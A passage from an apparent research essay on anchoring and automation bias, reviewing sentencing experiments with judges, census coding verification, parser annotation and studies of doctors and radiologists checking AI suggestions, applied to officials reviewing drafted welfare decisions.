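Lieder and colleagues found this pattern in experiments that varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately. People adjusted less when the cost of time was high and more when the cost of error was high, whether or not they had generated the anchor themselves. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike an ordinary anchoring experiment that it may not have measured the same effect. In their fourth study, anchoring was no stronger when people had less time. That also counts against this account, although a deadline is not quite the same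 as a cost for each extra second.

Even if the official is making good use of time, the applicant may not be getting a good decision, because an extra check takes the official's time while the applicant bears the consequences of an error. An office that judges its staff by the number of files they close gives them a reason to stop checking early. Calling the result a bias would blame the official's thinking when some of the fault lies in the office's targets.

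This account also doesn't easily explain why Schultze and colleagues' participants moved towards useless advice they could have ignored. The effort of thinking may explain why reviewers stay near a draft they started from, but a person who has already written down an answer saves no effort by moving it towards a useless number.

### Which explanation fits a drafted text

Inference combined with early stopping seems to best explain how an ordinary draft affects its reviewer. The draft's writer was trying to be right, the reviewer usually can't tell which way it errs, and every check takes time. The useless-advice experiments suggest that some additional pull remains when there is nothing to infer, but its size for finished drafts is unknown. In Li and colleagues' review of buying and selling prices, random numbers correlated half as strongly with people's answers as relevant numbers did, which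 suggests that the extra pull could be substantial.

All of this evidence concerns numbers. A decision letter differs because the reviewer can learn facts from it and save work by keeping its wording. An experiment on text would have to separate these two influences from what the reviewer infers about the drafter's judgment.

Researchers could write two accurate letters from one home care file. Both would propose the same award, but one would emphasise the applicant's falls and the other the daughter's help. Reviewers would first study the file and pass a short test on its facts, so that neither letter contained anything new to them. Some reviewers would toss a coin to choose their letter. The others would each get the version an experienced colleague had preferred, and different colleagues would have preferred different versions. In each group, some reviewers would edit the letter, and the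 rest would read it, hand it back and write their own.

Independent readers who didn't know which letter each reviewer had seen would then record which facts the final versions emphasised. The explanations predict different results in three of the four groups:

| Explanation | Coin toss chooses, reviewer edits | Colleague chooses, reviewer writes a new letter | Coin toss chooses, reviewer writes a new letter |
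|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers infer that the drafter chose the right emphasis | No difference between the two versions | Difference remains | No difference between the two versions |
| Reviewers stop early to save work | Difference remains | No difference between the two versions | No difference between the two versions |
| The draft changes which facts reviewers notice | Difference remains | Difference remains | Difference remains |

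Reviewers who tossed the coin and then wrote a new letter would test the last explanation most clearly. They could not learn anything from a colleague's choice or save work by keeping the draft. If their letters still emphasised the falls after they had read about them in the draft, the draft must have affected what they considered important. More than one process could be involved, so the size of the difference in each group would matter as much as whether there was one.

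## Whether experienced judges follow the sentence they are asked for

At the end of a German criminal trial, the prosecutor asks for a specific sentence, the defence proposes another, and the judge decides. The prosecutor's demand works much like a draft award of home care, because someone who knows the file proposes a number before the person with authority chooses one. The penal code leaves judges a lot of room, although its limits and their training to decide on the evidence should make them harder to sway. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison. For a rape case, the decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years.

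### Five German experiments

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave lawyers one of these two files, added a high or low number, and asked them for a sentence. The table shows five of their experiments. The sample sizes come from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues.

| Year | Participants | Source of the number | Low and high number (months) | Anchoring index |
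|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 19 young trial judges | Prosecutor | 2 (or 12) and 34 | 0.31 (or 0.45) |
| 2001 | 16 judges, averaging more than 15 years' experience | Computer science student acting as prosecutor | 12 and 34 | 0.35 |
| 2006 | 42 legal professionals | Journalist's question | 12 and 36 | 0.27 to 0.40 (estimate) |
| 2006 | 39 judges and prosecutors, averaging 13 years' experience | Number described as random | 3 and 9 | 0.33 |
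| 2006 | 52 junior lawyers | Loaded dice | 3 and 9 | about 0.4 (estimate) |

InThinking's *Englich and Mussweiler (2001)*, a page for psychology students, describes the first experiment. The judges had about nine months' experience on average. They read the rape case and the penal code for about 15 minutes, then learned what sentence the prosecutor had demanded. They said whether the demand was too low, adequate or too high, and gave their own sentence. The average sentence was 18.78 months after the low demand and 28.70 months after the high one.

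Sources differ on the low demand. InThinking gives it as 2 months, while Englich's review mentions 12 months for the 2001 work in general. Two months seems more likely for this experiment, because law students in a pilot study had proposed an average of 17 months, which is about equally far from 2 months and the high demand of 34.

Judges might reasonably follow a prosecutor's demand because they respect the prosecutor's opinion, so the demands in the second experiment in the table came from a first-year computer science student. High and low demands still left sentences almost eight months apart. *Anchoring effect* adds that law students' sentences shifted to a similar degree, and concludes that anchoring does not depend on expertise.

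With only sixteen judges, the experiment can't establish on its own that experienced judges follow such demands, let alone that they follow them as much as students do. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effect at 0.92 standard deviations, but their 95% interval, converted to the same units, runs from about −0.3 to 2.2.

### Numbers from a journalist and a pair of dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) tested numbers that judges had even less reason to consider. In its first experiment, a journalist asked some participants whether the sentence in the rape case would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. According to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, the higher number led to sentences 32% longer. If the group with the lower number averaged between 20 and 30 months, the anchoring index was between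 0.27 and 0.40.

A judge might still suppose that a journalist had heard something about the case. For the next experiment, Englich and her colleagues recruited judges and prosecutors at a training conference and gave them the shoplifting file, about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They set the prosecutor's demand at either three or nine months on probation and told participants that the number was randomly generated and did not reflect any legal expertise. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* reports average sentences of about 4 months after the lower demand and 6 months after the higher one.

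Participants may not have believed those instructions, so in another group, junior lawyers produced the number themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give 3 or 9. They wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Those who threw a 9 again gave longer sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues put the difference at 0.80 standard deviations. All the sentences were between 1 and 12 months, so a standard deviation of about 3 months within each group is plausible. That would make the gap 2.4 months and the index 0.4.

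The dice experiment is the legal counterpart of the wheel-of-fortune experiment, and its result is hard to reconcile with the information view. Pooling the two experiments with random numbers, weighted by sample size, gives an effect of about 0.72 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.3 to 1.2). The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

But the procedure may have encouraged some participants to use the number. They had written it down as the prosecutor's demand, said whether it was too high or too low, and then acted as the judge. Some may have thought the role required them to treat it as a real demand. When asked afterwards, 21% said the number had been relevant to their sentence. Englich suggests that these participants may have noticed that the number had influenced them, rather than believing that it should.

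In another experiment, legal experts threw the dice and then sorted words on a screen into incriminating and exculpatory arguments. They recognised the incriminating arguments faster after a high number than after a low one. This supports the idea that a demand changes which facts come to mind, but later studies failed to replicate a key result of the same theory, so it is risky to rely on one such finding.

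### What experience changed

Across these experiments, Englich found that experience made judges more confident in their sentences but no less likely to follow the demand. Confidence was also unrelated to how far a person had moved toward the demand. If this is right, an office can't use reviewers' confidence to decide whose approvals need a second look.

The claim about random numbers and experienced judges is narrower than it may sound, because the lawyers who threw the dice were beginners. The researchers simply told the experienced judges and prosecutors that their number was random.

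Whether participants have to evaluate the suggested sentence may matter more than how experienced they are. In another experiment, published by Englich in 2005, the participants were trainee lawyers, and a spectator in the courtroom shouted either "Give him five years" or "Set him free". Bystranowski and colleagues list two results from this work, an effect of 0.92 standard deviations among 90 people and one of only 0.16 among 84. Imhoff and Nickolaus explain in *Combined Anchoring* (2021) that anchoring could disappear when participants did not have to judge whether the heckler's sentence was too high or too low. This probably accounts for the smaller effect.

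Unlike a judge, a reviewer has to make that comparison, because approving a draft means deciding whether its number is right. The German experiments may therefore represent reviewers better than they represent judges. The wider evidence doesn't clearly show whether making the comparison strengthens the effect. In legal experiments that tested a high number against a low one, the effect averaged 1.06 standard deviations when participants had to make the comparison and 0.78 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In those that tested a number against no number, requiring the comparison made no difference.

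### A defence that starts from the prosecution's figure

A judge also hears from the defence, which might counter an excessive demand. *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) reports a two-stage test of whether it does. In the first stage, 42 lawyers acting for the defence read the rape case with a prosecution demand of either 12 or 34 months and made their own recommendations. These ranged from acquittal to 30 months and were higher among lawyers who had seen the higher demand.

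None of the lawyers said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor. They described strategies such as rebutting the prosecution, asking for the lowest possible sentence or aiming for probation. Englich concludes that the influence was unintended, but the estate agents who denied using the listing price show that such answers are weak evidence. A lawyer may also have a good reason to ask for more when the prosecution does, because a very low figure might look unserious beside a demand for 34 months.

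In the second stage, 42 judges and prosecutors read the case, the prosecution's demand, and a recommendation from one of the defence lawyers who had seen that same demand. Their sentences were again higher when the prosecution had asked for 34 months. Englich's review attributes this mainly to the defence's recommendation, but the original abstract attributes it only partly to the defence.

An office could reproduce this problem by adding a second reviewer. Suppose a draft proposes 40 hours of home care, and a colleague who would otherwise have recommended 20 reads it and recommends 28. The official who makes the final decision sees both figures and may treat the second as an independent check. The draft would influence the award both directly and through the colleague.

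### Which of two demands counts more

Englich and her colleagues argued that speaking first gives the prosecution an unfair advantage. In unpublished work with Rost, described in her review, Englich changed only the order of the two demands. Judges gave lower sentences when the defence went first. In another version, the prosecution's demand had no detectable effect once the judge had heard the defence ask for one month.

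Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the order again with 475 advanced law students in a preregistered experiment. The students read a file on a man who had killed another by hitting him over the head with a bottle. It included police, medical and witness reports, both closing speeches and the relevant law. Unlike most of the German participants, they did not have to say whether either demand was too high or too low. The average sentences, in months, were:

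| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence when prosecution came first | Sentence when defence came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the demands made almost no difference, and the defence's demand influenced sentences at least as much as the prosecution's. Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added 13 to 15 months to the average sentence, an anchoring index of about 0.3. Lowering the defence's demand by 48 months took off 17 to 18 months, an index of about 0.36. These results are a problem for the version of the anchoring view in which the first number has special influence.

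This experiment carries more weight than the unpublished work because it is larger, but the students could turn back to the first demand before deciding, which may have weakened any effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that real judges take notes and can also look back. Most reviewers with a file open can too. The experiment also fixed the defence's demand in advance. In a real trial, the prosecution could still gain from speaking first if its demand led the defence to recommend a higher sentence.

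The students' sentences varied much more when the prosecution's and defence's demands were far apart. The standard deviation was 14 to 21 months when the demands differed by 30 months, and 28 to 31 months when they differed by 126. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than each student averaging the two. However, the sentences would also vary more if every student compromised but to different degrees. If one student goes 40% of the way from the defence's figure to the prosecution's and another goes 60%, their sentences differ by 6 months when the demands are 30 months apart, and by 25 months when they are 126 months apart.

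The quality of the arguments seemed to matter less than the sentence demanded. Englich and Rost gave judges either strong or weak defence arguments, which experienced judges had rated beforehand. Participants could tell which were strong, but the arguments had no detectable effect on their sentences, while the prosecution's demand did. Anyone using the speeches mainly for information should have responded to both. In an office, a draft's number may likewise influence the reviewer even when the draft's reasons are poor.

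### American judges and numbers they should ignore

In the United States, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested judges with numbers that should have had little or no bearing on the decision. In an experiment published in 2000, judges set damages in a civil case. Some first read the defendant's motion to dismiss the case, which raised a meritless objection that mentioned $75,000. Bystranowski and colleagues report that, among 116 participants, seeing the figure moved awards towards it by 0.42 standard deviations.

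In 2005, the same three researchers tested judges with a figure from evidence that the law barred them from considering. The effects were 0.58 standard deviations in one comparison and 0.86 in another. Following such a figure breaks a legal rule, but it isn't necessarily poor reasoning, because a sum that a claimant named in private, for example, may be some evidence of what the claim is worth.

In a third experiment, from 2009, mentioning an award from a television court show had an effect of 0.69 standard deviations among 82 participants. The Law Project, which seems to be describing the same experiment, reports that compensation rose by 700%. The two figures are compatible if awards varied enormously between judges, because a few huge awards can greatly increase both the average and the standard deviation. Damages, unlike most prison sentences, have no natural upper limit, so percentages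 can make anchoring look more uniform than it is.

Later results from this group were mixed. A 2015 paper reported an effect of 0.95 among 58 American participants and 0.46 among 112 Canadians. In another experiment in the same paper, the effect was 0.33 for a low number and 0.14 for a high one, and neither was clearly different from zero. Figures that judges should ignore can evidently influence them, but not every figure does, and the size of the effect varies.

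### What the legal experiments show together

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. They report Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples. The average effect was 0.58 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.73) when studies compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) when they compared a high number with a low one.

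The second figure should be larger whenever the low demand lowers sentences and the high demand raises them. Suppose judges who receive no demand give an average of 20 months, with a standard deviation of 10. A low demand brings the average down to 16 months, and a high one brings it up to 25. These shifts are 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, so the low-demand and high-demand groups are 0.9 standard deviations apart.

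Bystranowski and colleagues also suggest that people who receive no number may start from figures of their own, which would make their answers more varied. That extra variation would lower d even if the gap in months stayed the same.

For an office, 0.58 corresponds more closely to the effect of introducing drafts, and 0.91 to the effect of replacing low drafts with high ones.

Both averages are probably too high, because small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. If none were missing, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average. Bystranowski and colleagues used a method called trim-and-fill, which adds estimated results to make the scatter even. It added 14 results to each group and reduced the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. These corrections are rough, because the method performs poorly when true effects differ between studies, as they probably do here.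 The ten unpublished results that compared giving people a number with giving them none also had a larger average effect than the published ones, the opposite of what publication bias would predict.

Anchors influenced legal professionals slightly less than lay people. The average effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people when an anchor was compared with no anchor, and 0.84 and 0.94 when a high anchor was compared with a low one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the professional group included law students. Expertise may therefore offer a little protection, as it did among estate agents, but the evidence does not show that it offers much.

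Longer files may also weaken anchoring slightly. In comparisons between a number and no number, the average effect was 0.43 when participants read more than 1,000 words and 0.55 when they read less. But file length made almost no difference in comparisons between high and low numbers, so an office shouldn't assume that a long file will protect its reviewers from anchoring.

### When a demand is evidence

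A supporter of the information view can accept most of these results and deny that they show bias. Prosecutors see many cases and generally ask for longer sentences for worse crimes. An inexperienced judge unsure whether 15 or 30 months is usual can learn something from the demand, even if the file contains every fact about the crime. Judges given identical files also differ widely in their sentences, so considering another lawyer's opinion could make them more consistent. But the prosecutor is a partisan, so a judge should give the demand less weight than a neutral colleague's proposal.

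Experiments on damages show how difficult it is to tell whether a requested figure influences people as information or shifts their answers directly. Chapman and Bornstein (1996) asked undergraduates to act as jurors in injury cases and varied how much the claimant requested. Higher requests led to higher awards without changing how badly participants thought the claimant had been hurt, which suggests that they were not using the request as evidence of harm. But higher requests also made them think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury, so the request influenced, rightly or not, at least one belief about the facts.

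Legal limits on damages can also act as anchors, even though lawmakers intend them to hold awards down. Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999) found that high limits on punitive damages made awards larger and more varied than having no limit. Participants may have read the limit as a sign of what is normal under the law. An office that prints "maximum 60 hours" on its home care forms could similarly increase the hours awarded to people who need 20.

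The best way to isolate the role of information is to vary a number's relevance within one experiment, as Glöckner and Englich did in 2015. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, sentences in one of their experiments differed by 1.49 standard deviations between high and low numbers when the numbers were relevant, and by 0.74 when they were not. Imhoff and Nickolaus describe the irrelevant numbers as having no effect. The interval for the 0.74 only just excludes zero, so the disagreement may result from the choice of statistical test. Both accounts agree that relevance strengthened the effect. However, in another experiment from the same paper, irrelevant numbers changed sentences about as much as a prosecutor's demand did.

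Across all the legal studies, the relevance of a number made little difference to its effect. When studies compared seeing a number with seeing none, the average effect was 0.52 for irrelevant numbers, 0.57 for numbers from an interested party and 0.59 for numbers that judges had good reason to use. Under the information view, the effect should rise much more with relevance. However, these categories are broad, and the studies in them differ in other ways.

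Englich cites analyses of court files in which sentences closely followed the prosecution's requests, and Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a study of a California court in which sentences followed the probation officer's suggestion. These records come from real cases, but they can't show that the recommendations influenced the judges. Severe crimes lead to both high recommendations and long sentences, so the two would rise together even if judges ignored the recommendations.

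Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) tested whether sentences follow a wrong recommendation by using arithmetic mistakes in sentencing worksheets, the forms courts use to calculate a recommended sentence from official guidelines. If two crimes are equally serious but an addition error gives one a higher recommendation, the seriousness of the crime can't explain a longer sentence. This comparison can isolate the recommendation's influence in real cases. It can't show that following the recommendation was unreasonable, because a judge who doesn't know about the error has good reason to trust the worksheet. Experiments that use random numbers avoid that objection, but their sentences are hypothetical.

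## Whether people reviewing a suggested answer catch its errors

The courtroom experiments can't count how many mistaken sentences a sentencing demand produced, because there is no exact correct length for a prison sentence. Labels, categories and diagnoses usually have an accepted right answer, so researchers can place an error in a suggestion and see whether reviewers catch it. National statistics offices were measuring this long before AI systems offered suggestions, because they employed hundreds of people to classify census answers and others to check the work.

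### Checking a code that someone else chose

A census coder might read a person's description of their job and assign it a number from a list of occupations. In dependent verification, a second coder sees that number next to the description and changes it only if it seems wrong. In independent verification, the second coder assigns a number without seeing the first, and the office then compares the two.

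Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that people doing dependent verification, in which the checker sees the original code, tended to leave wrong codes unchanged. The Swedish statistics office often assumed that half of all errors would go uncorrected. A study of the 1965 census had tested the method by having three especially skilled coders independently recode checked records. The majority's code counted as correct, and an expert decided when all three disagreed.

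Checking removed a smaller share of the errors on harder questions. In one of the four samples, the original coders made 19 errors in recording each person's relationship to the head of the household, and checking reduced these to 9, or by 53%. For the person's industry, which required a three-digit code, checking reduced the errors from 80 to 53, or by 34%.

Lyberg warns that these figures may exaggerate the method's failure. All three skilled coders agreed on only 86% of the industry codes. When they split two to one, a checker who kept the minority's code was counted as making an error, even though one of the skilled coders had chosen the same code.

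Surviving errors also don't prove that the first code influenced the checker. An answer confusing enough to mislead one coder may also mislead a second who works alone. However, studies that compared checkers who saw the first code with checkers who didn't convinced American officials that the influence was real. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) concludes from work on other kinds of data that a checker who sees the original coder's work tends to be biased towards it.

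Their agency, the National Center for Health Statistics, switched to independent verification of the causes on death certificates starting with the 1970 data. Two more coders separately coded a tenth of each batch, and a computer accepted any code that at least two of the three had entered. If the original coder's error rate was above 5%, a fourth coder redid the whole batch.

Independent verification costs more and can still produce wrong codes. Two careless coders who miss the same instruction can outvote a careful one. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which an expert rejected between 0.7% and 1.8% of the codes that coders had agreed on.

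He also questions the usual practice of having the best people check everyone else's work. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 20% of records, another makes them in 10%, and checkers from either group catch half of the errors. If the better group checks the weaker group's work, 10% of the records will still be wrong, compared with only 5% if the groups swap roles. This calculation holds only if weaker coders catch as large a share of errors as stronger ones, but Lyberg found that this share was fairly stable. Managers resisted the idea. An office that uses drafts might likewise gain more by having its most skilled staff improve the drafts than review bad ones.

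Later research was consistent with the rule of thumb. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report that checkers missed at least 50% of coding errors in their experiments. People who checked a list of homes did better, adding 81% of the missing ones. A missing house may be easier to notice than a wrong industry code, because the checker can see the house without interpreting anything.

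Lyberg and colleagues looked to psychology for an explanation. Beck and colleagues summarise their account as four principles:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it fully.
- They rely on mental shortcuts instead of assessing each case.
- Liking, familiarity or trust in a source can override their reasoning.
- They expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume that there is a reason for each suggestion.

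The first two principles fit an official who stops checking early. The fourth is close to the information view, because the first coder usually had a reason for choosing the code, and assuming there was one is a mistake only when the code is wrong.

### Editing a parser's output

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared reviewers who received different drafts of the same work. The drafts were grammatical descriptions of sentences, which give each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relationship between the two. Programs called parsers produce such descriptions automatically. Researchers measure a parser's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference version, which is often a parser's output that people have corrected. Any mistakes those people miss stay in the reference version and are treated as correct.

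The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one annotator wrote a grammatical description from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed the output of another parser, RBG. This produced three reference versions, each based on a different draft. The table shows how often the parsers matched each version on both a word's connection to another word and the type of relationship.

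| Draft behind the reference version | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were equally accurate when scored against the version that a person had drafted, but each scored higher than the other against the corrected version of its own output. Turbo's error rate fell 39%, from 17.7% to 10.8%, although its output had not changed. Averaged across both parsers, the apparent reduction was 34% to 49%, depending on the measure. Each parser also seemed to make 11% to 24% fewer errors when scored against the other's corrected output, presumably because the two made some of the same choices.

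This is strong evidence that the content of a draft affects the final version. The reviewers did not know whether a draft came from a person or a program, so neither faith in machines nor distrust of them can explain the result. They had trained for two months and worked on similar sentences for another five. To approve a word, they had to delete a mark on its line, so they couldn't approve it by skipping it. This suggests that a compulsory "I have checked this" box in an office wouldn't remove a draft's influence.

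However, every reviewer in the experiment had a draft of some kind, so the comparison can't show how much the person's draft influenced its reviewer.

For each sentence, a fifth annotator who had not worked on it then ranked the versions wherever they differed. These annotators preferred the human-drafted version in 57% to 64% of the disagreements. They preferred it 74% to 85% of the time when the reviewer had approved an annotation that only one parser had produced, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had produced the same annotation.

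Most of the harm from the parsers' drafts therefore came from choices that only one parser made. Where the parsers agreed, following them changed the answer without clearly making it much worse, as the information view predicts. An office with two drafting systems could have reviewers start with the places where the systems disagree. But all five annotators had learned the work together, so the judges' preferences may reflect shared habits rather than which answer was correct.

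Berzak and colleagues contrast their findings with those of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated text. Its creators reported in 1993 that correcting a program's output was faster than annotating from scratch and gave more consistent and better results. The speed advantage may well be real, but consistency is weaker evidence of quality when people have corrected the same draft.

### Which errors people notice

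Beck and colleagues put different kinds of error into suggested answers to questions whose right answers were known. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each person ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table had a number above it, supposedly from an AI system, such as the company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020. Participants had to say whether the number was correct. The researchers had written all the suggestions themselves and based the errors on ones that real language models had made in the same task.

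Everyone first saw the same three tables, with suggestions that were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers measured performance only on the remaining seven suggestions, of which four were incorrect and three were correct. A participant who accepted all seven would have scored 43%, and one who rejected them all, 57%. The participants averaged between 66% and 68%.

Reviewers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, such as two that were swapped, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the definitions in the instructions, even though those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. They would have caught 50% by tossing a coin.

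In another table, 79% of participants rejected a correct suggestion about BlackBerry. Recognising that it was correct required knowing about two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. People who automatically deferred to the machine would have accepted the suggestion, so deference is probably not the main explanation for the 31% either. More likely, many participants did not understand the rules, which led them to accept a wrong figure in one table and reject a right one in the other.

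The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused. It does support the information view's prediction that reviewers mostly catch the errors they can easily check. But a misapplied rule may do more harm than a misprint, and it is harder to check. An official would probably notice if a draft gave an applicant's age as 48 instead of 84, but might not notice that it had applied the wrong definition of night care.

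#### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes

Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, people may already have been trying as hard as they could, or some may not have understood the rule, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference either. The anchoring view might have predicted that three correct suggestions would make people careless, and the discounting view's claim about algorithm aversion would predict that three wrong ones would make them reject good suggestions later. Participants did reject correct suggestions slightly more often after three wrong ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ten tables may be too few for trust to rise or fall much, and participants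 could check each suggestion against the evidence in its table without relying on the system's record.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated study. Those with a more favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate, though they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The association remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but it may still have another cause, because researchers can't assign attitudes at random.

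Sceptical reviewers would not necessarily help an office. In the experiment, more than half of the suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, which favoured people who tended to reject suggestions. If 95% of an office's drafts were right, the same scepticism would mostly produce needless corrections.

#### Having to supply the right answer

Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they called a suggestion wrong. According to the paper's abstract, this requirement made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The full results show that these participants missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' other characteristics.

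Whether making reviewers justify their changes improves overall accuracy would depend on the quality of the drafts. When most suggestions are right, avoiding needless corrections does more for overall accuracy than catching a few extra errors, so the rule could even improve an office's average. But the people whose drafts were wrong would be worse off. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another work out the right answer. The first group would then have no reason to approve a doubtful draft to save itself work.

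### Radiologists and wrong labels

Wrong suggestions can also mislead doctors, who know far more about their work than online participants know about emissions rules. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

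Experience seems to have protected radiologists from anchoring much more than it protected judges in the sentencing experiments. But even the most experienced group of radiologists misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images.

The AI system did not exist, and the researchers chose its suggestions themselves. All ten suggestions in the practice set were right, which gave the radiologists some reason to rely on the ones that followed, but 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment were wrong. A real system that was wrong 30% of the time might never reach a clinic, or might soon lose its users' trust. A real system's mistakes may also be harder or easier to spot than the ones the researchers invented.

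The drop from 80% to 20% also combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If the least experienced radiologists would have got 60% of the images right without suggestions, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges the evidence too limited to establish how much reliance on AI harms doctors' performance.

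Results from real screening are much more reassuring. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If radiologists had overlooked many of the cancers the system missed, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds with AI support. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that AI support can work well overall, but not how often radiologists caught the system's errors, since the system may have made few that mattered.

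### Doctors and wrong diagnoses from language models

According to Sánchez, a randomised trial found that wrong diagnostic advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) also cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading language model was wrong.

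In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three formats. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes. Where the third column of the table gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses that came with a sound explanation, and the higher figure is for those that came with a faulty one.

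| Format of the advice | Cases in which the model's main diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with working alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

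Radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses were the most likely to adopt the top one when it was wrong. This was the most surprising result, because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on the first diagnosis too early. Perhaps seeing the alternatives made the radiologists feel that somebody had already considered and rejected those diagnoses.

But each percentage for wrong advice comes from only a few cases, and the cases differed between formats. Some of the list's wrong diagnoses may have been especially plausible, and radiologists working alone may often have made the same mistakes. Radiologists who saw the list were not significantly less accurate overall than those without help, even though the list's first diagnosis was wrong more often than the advice in the other formats.

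Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped the most, but the advice that included it was also right most often. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the model's errors, but it was not significant when they included only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That restriction left out many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. This fits the earlier experiments in which explanations improved reliance overall without helping people reject bad advice.

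#### What doctors would have said anyway

A doctor and a machine can independently reach the same wrong diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and made suggestions, but a random draw decided whether the doctor saw them.

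Doctors' first diagnoses matched the assistant's wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when the suggestions were visible and 38.8% of the time when they were hidden. More than two-thirds of the cases in which doctors seemed to accept wrong advice might therefore have turned out the same without it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish whether the assistant misled anyone.

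In this experiment, the doctor and the assistant were likely to make some of the same errors by coincidence, because the assistant's only information was the conversation between doctor and patient. If the doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, the doctor and the assistant could both reach the same wrong conclusion. The comparison is also less clean than random assignment would normally make it, because seeing the suggestions could change the doctor's questions, and therefore which cases the assistant got wrong.

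Showing the suggestions helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. However, the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, as they could have in a real consultation. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

A larger simulation, with 223 health professionals, found clearer harm from wrong advice. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without help. The paper also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can grow tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

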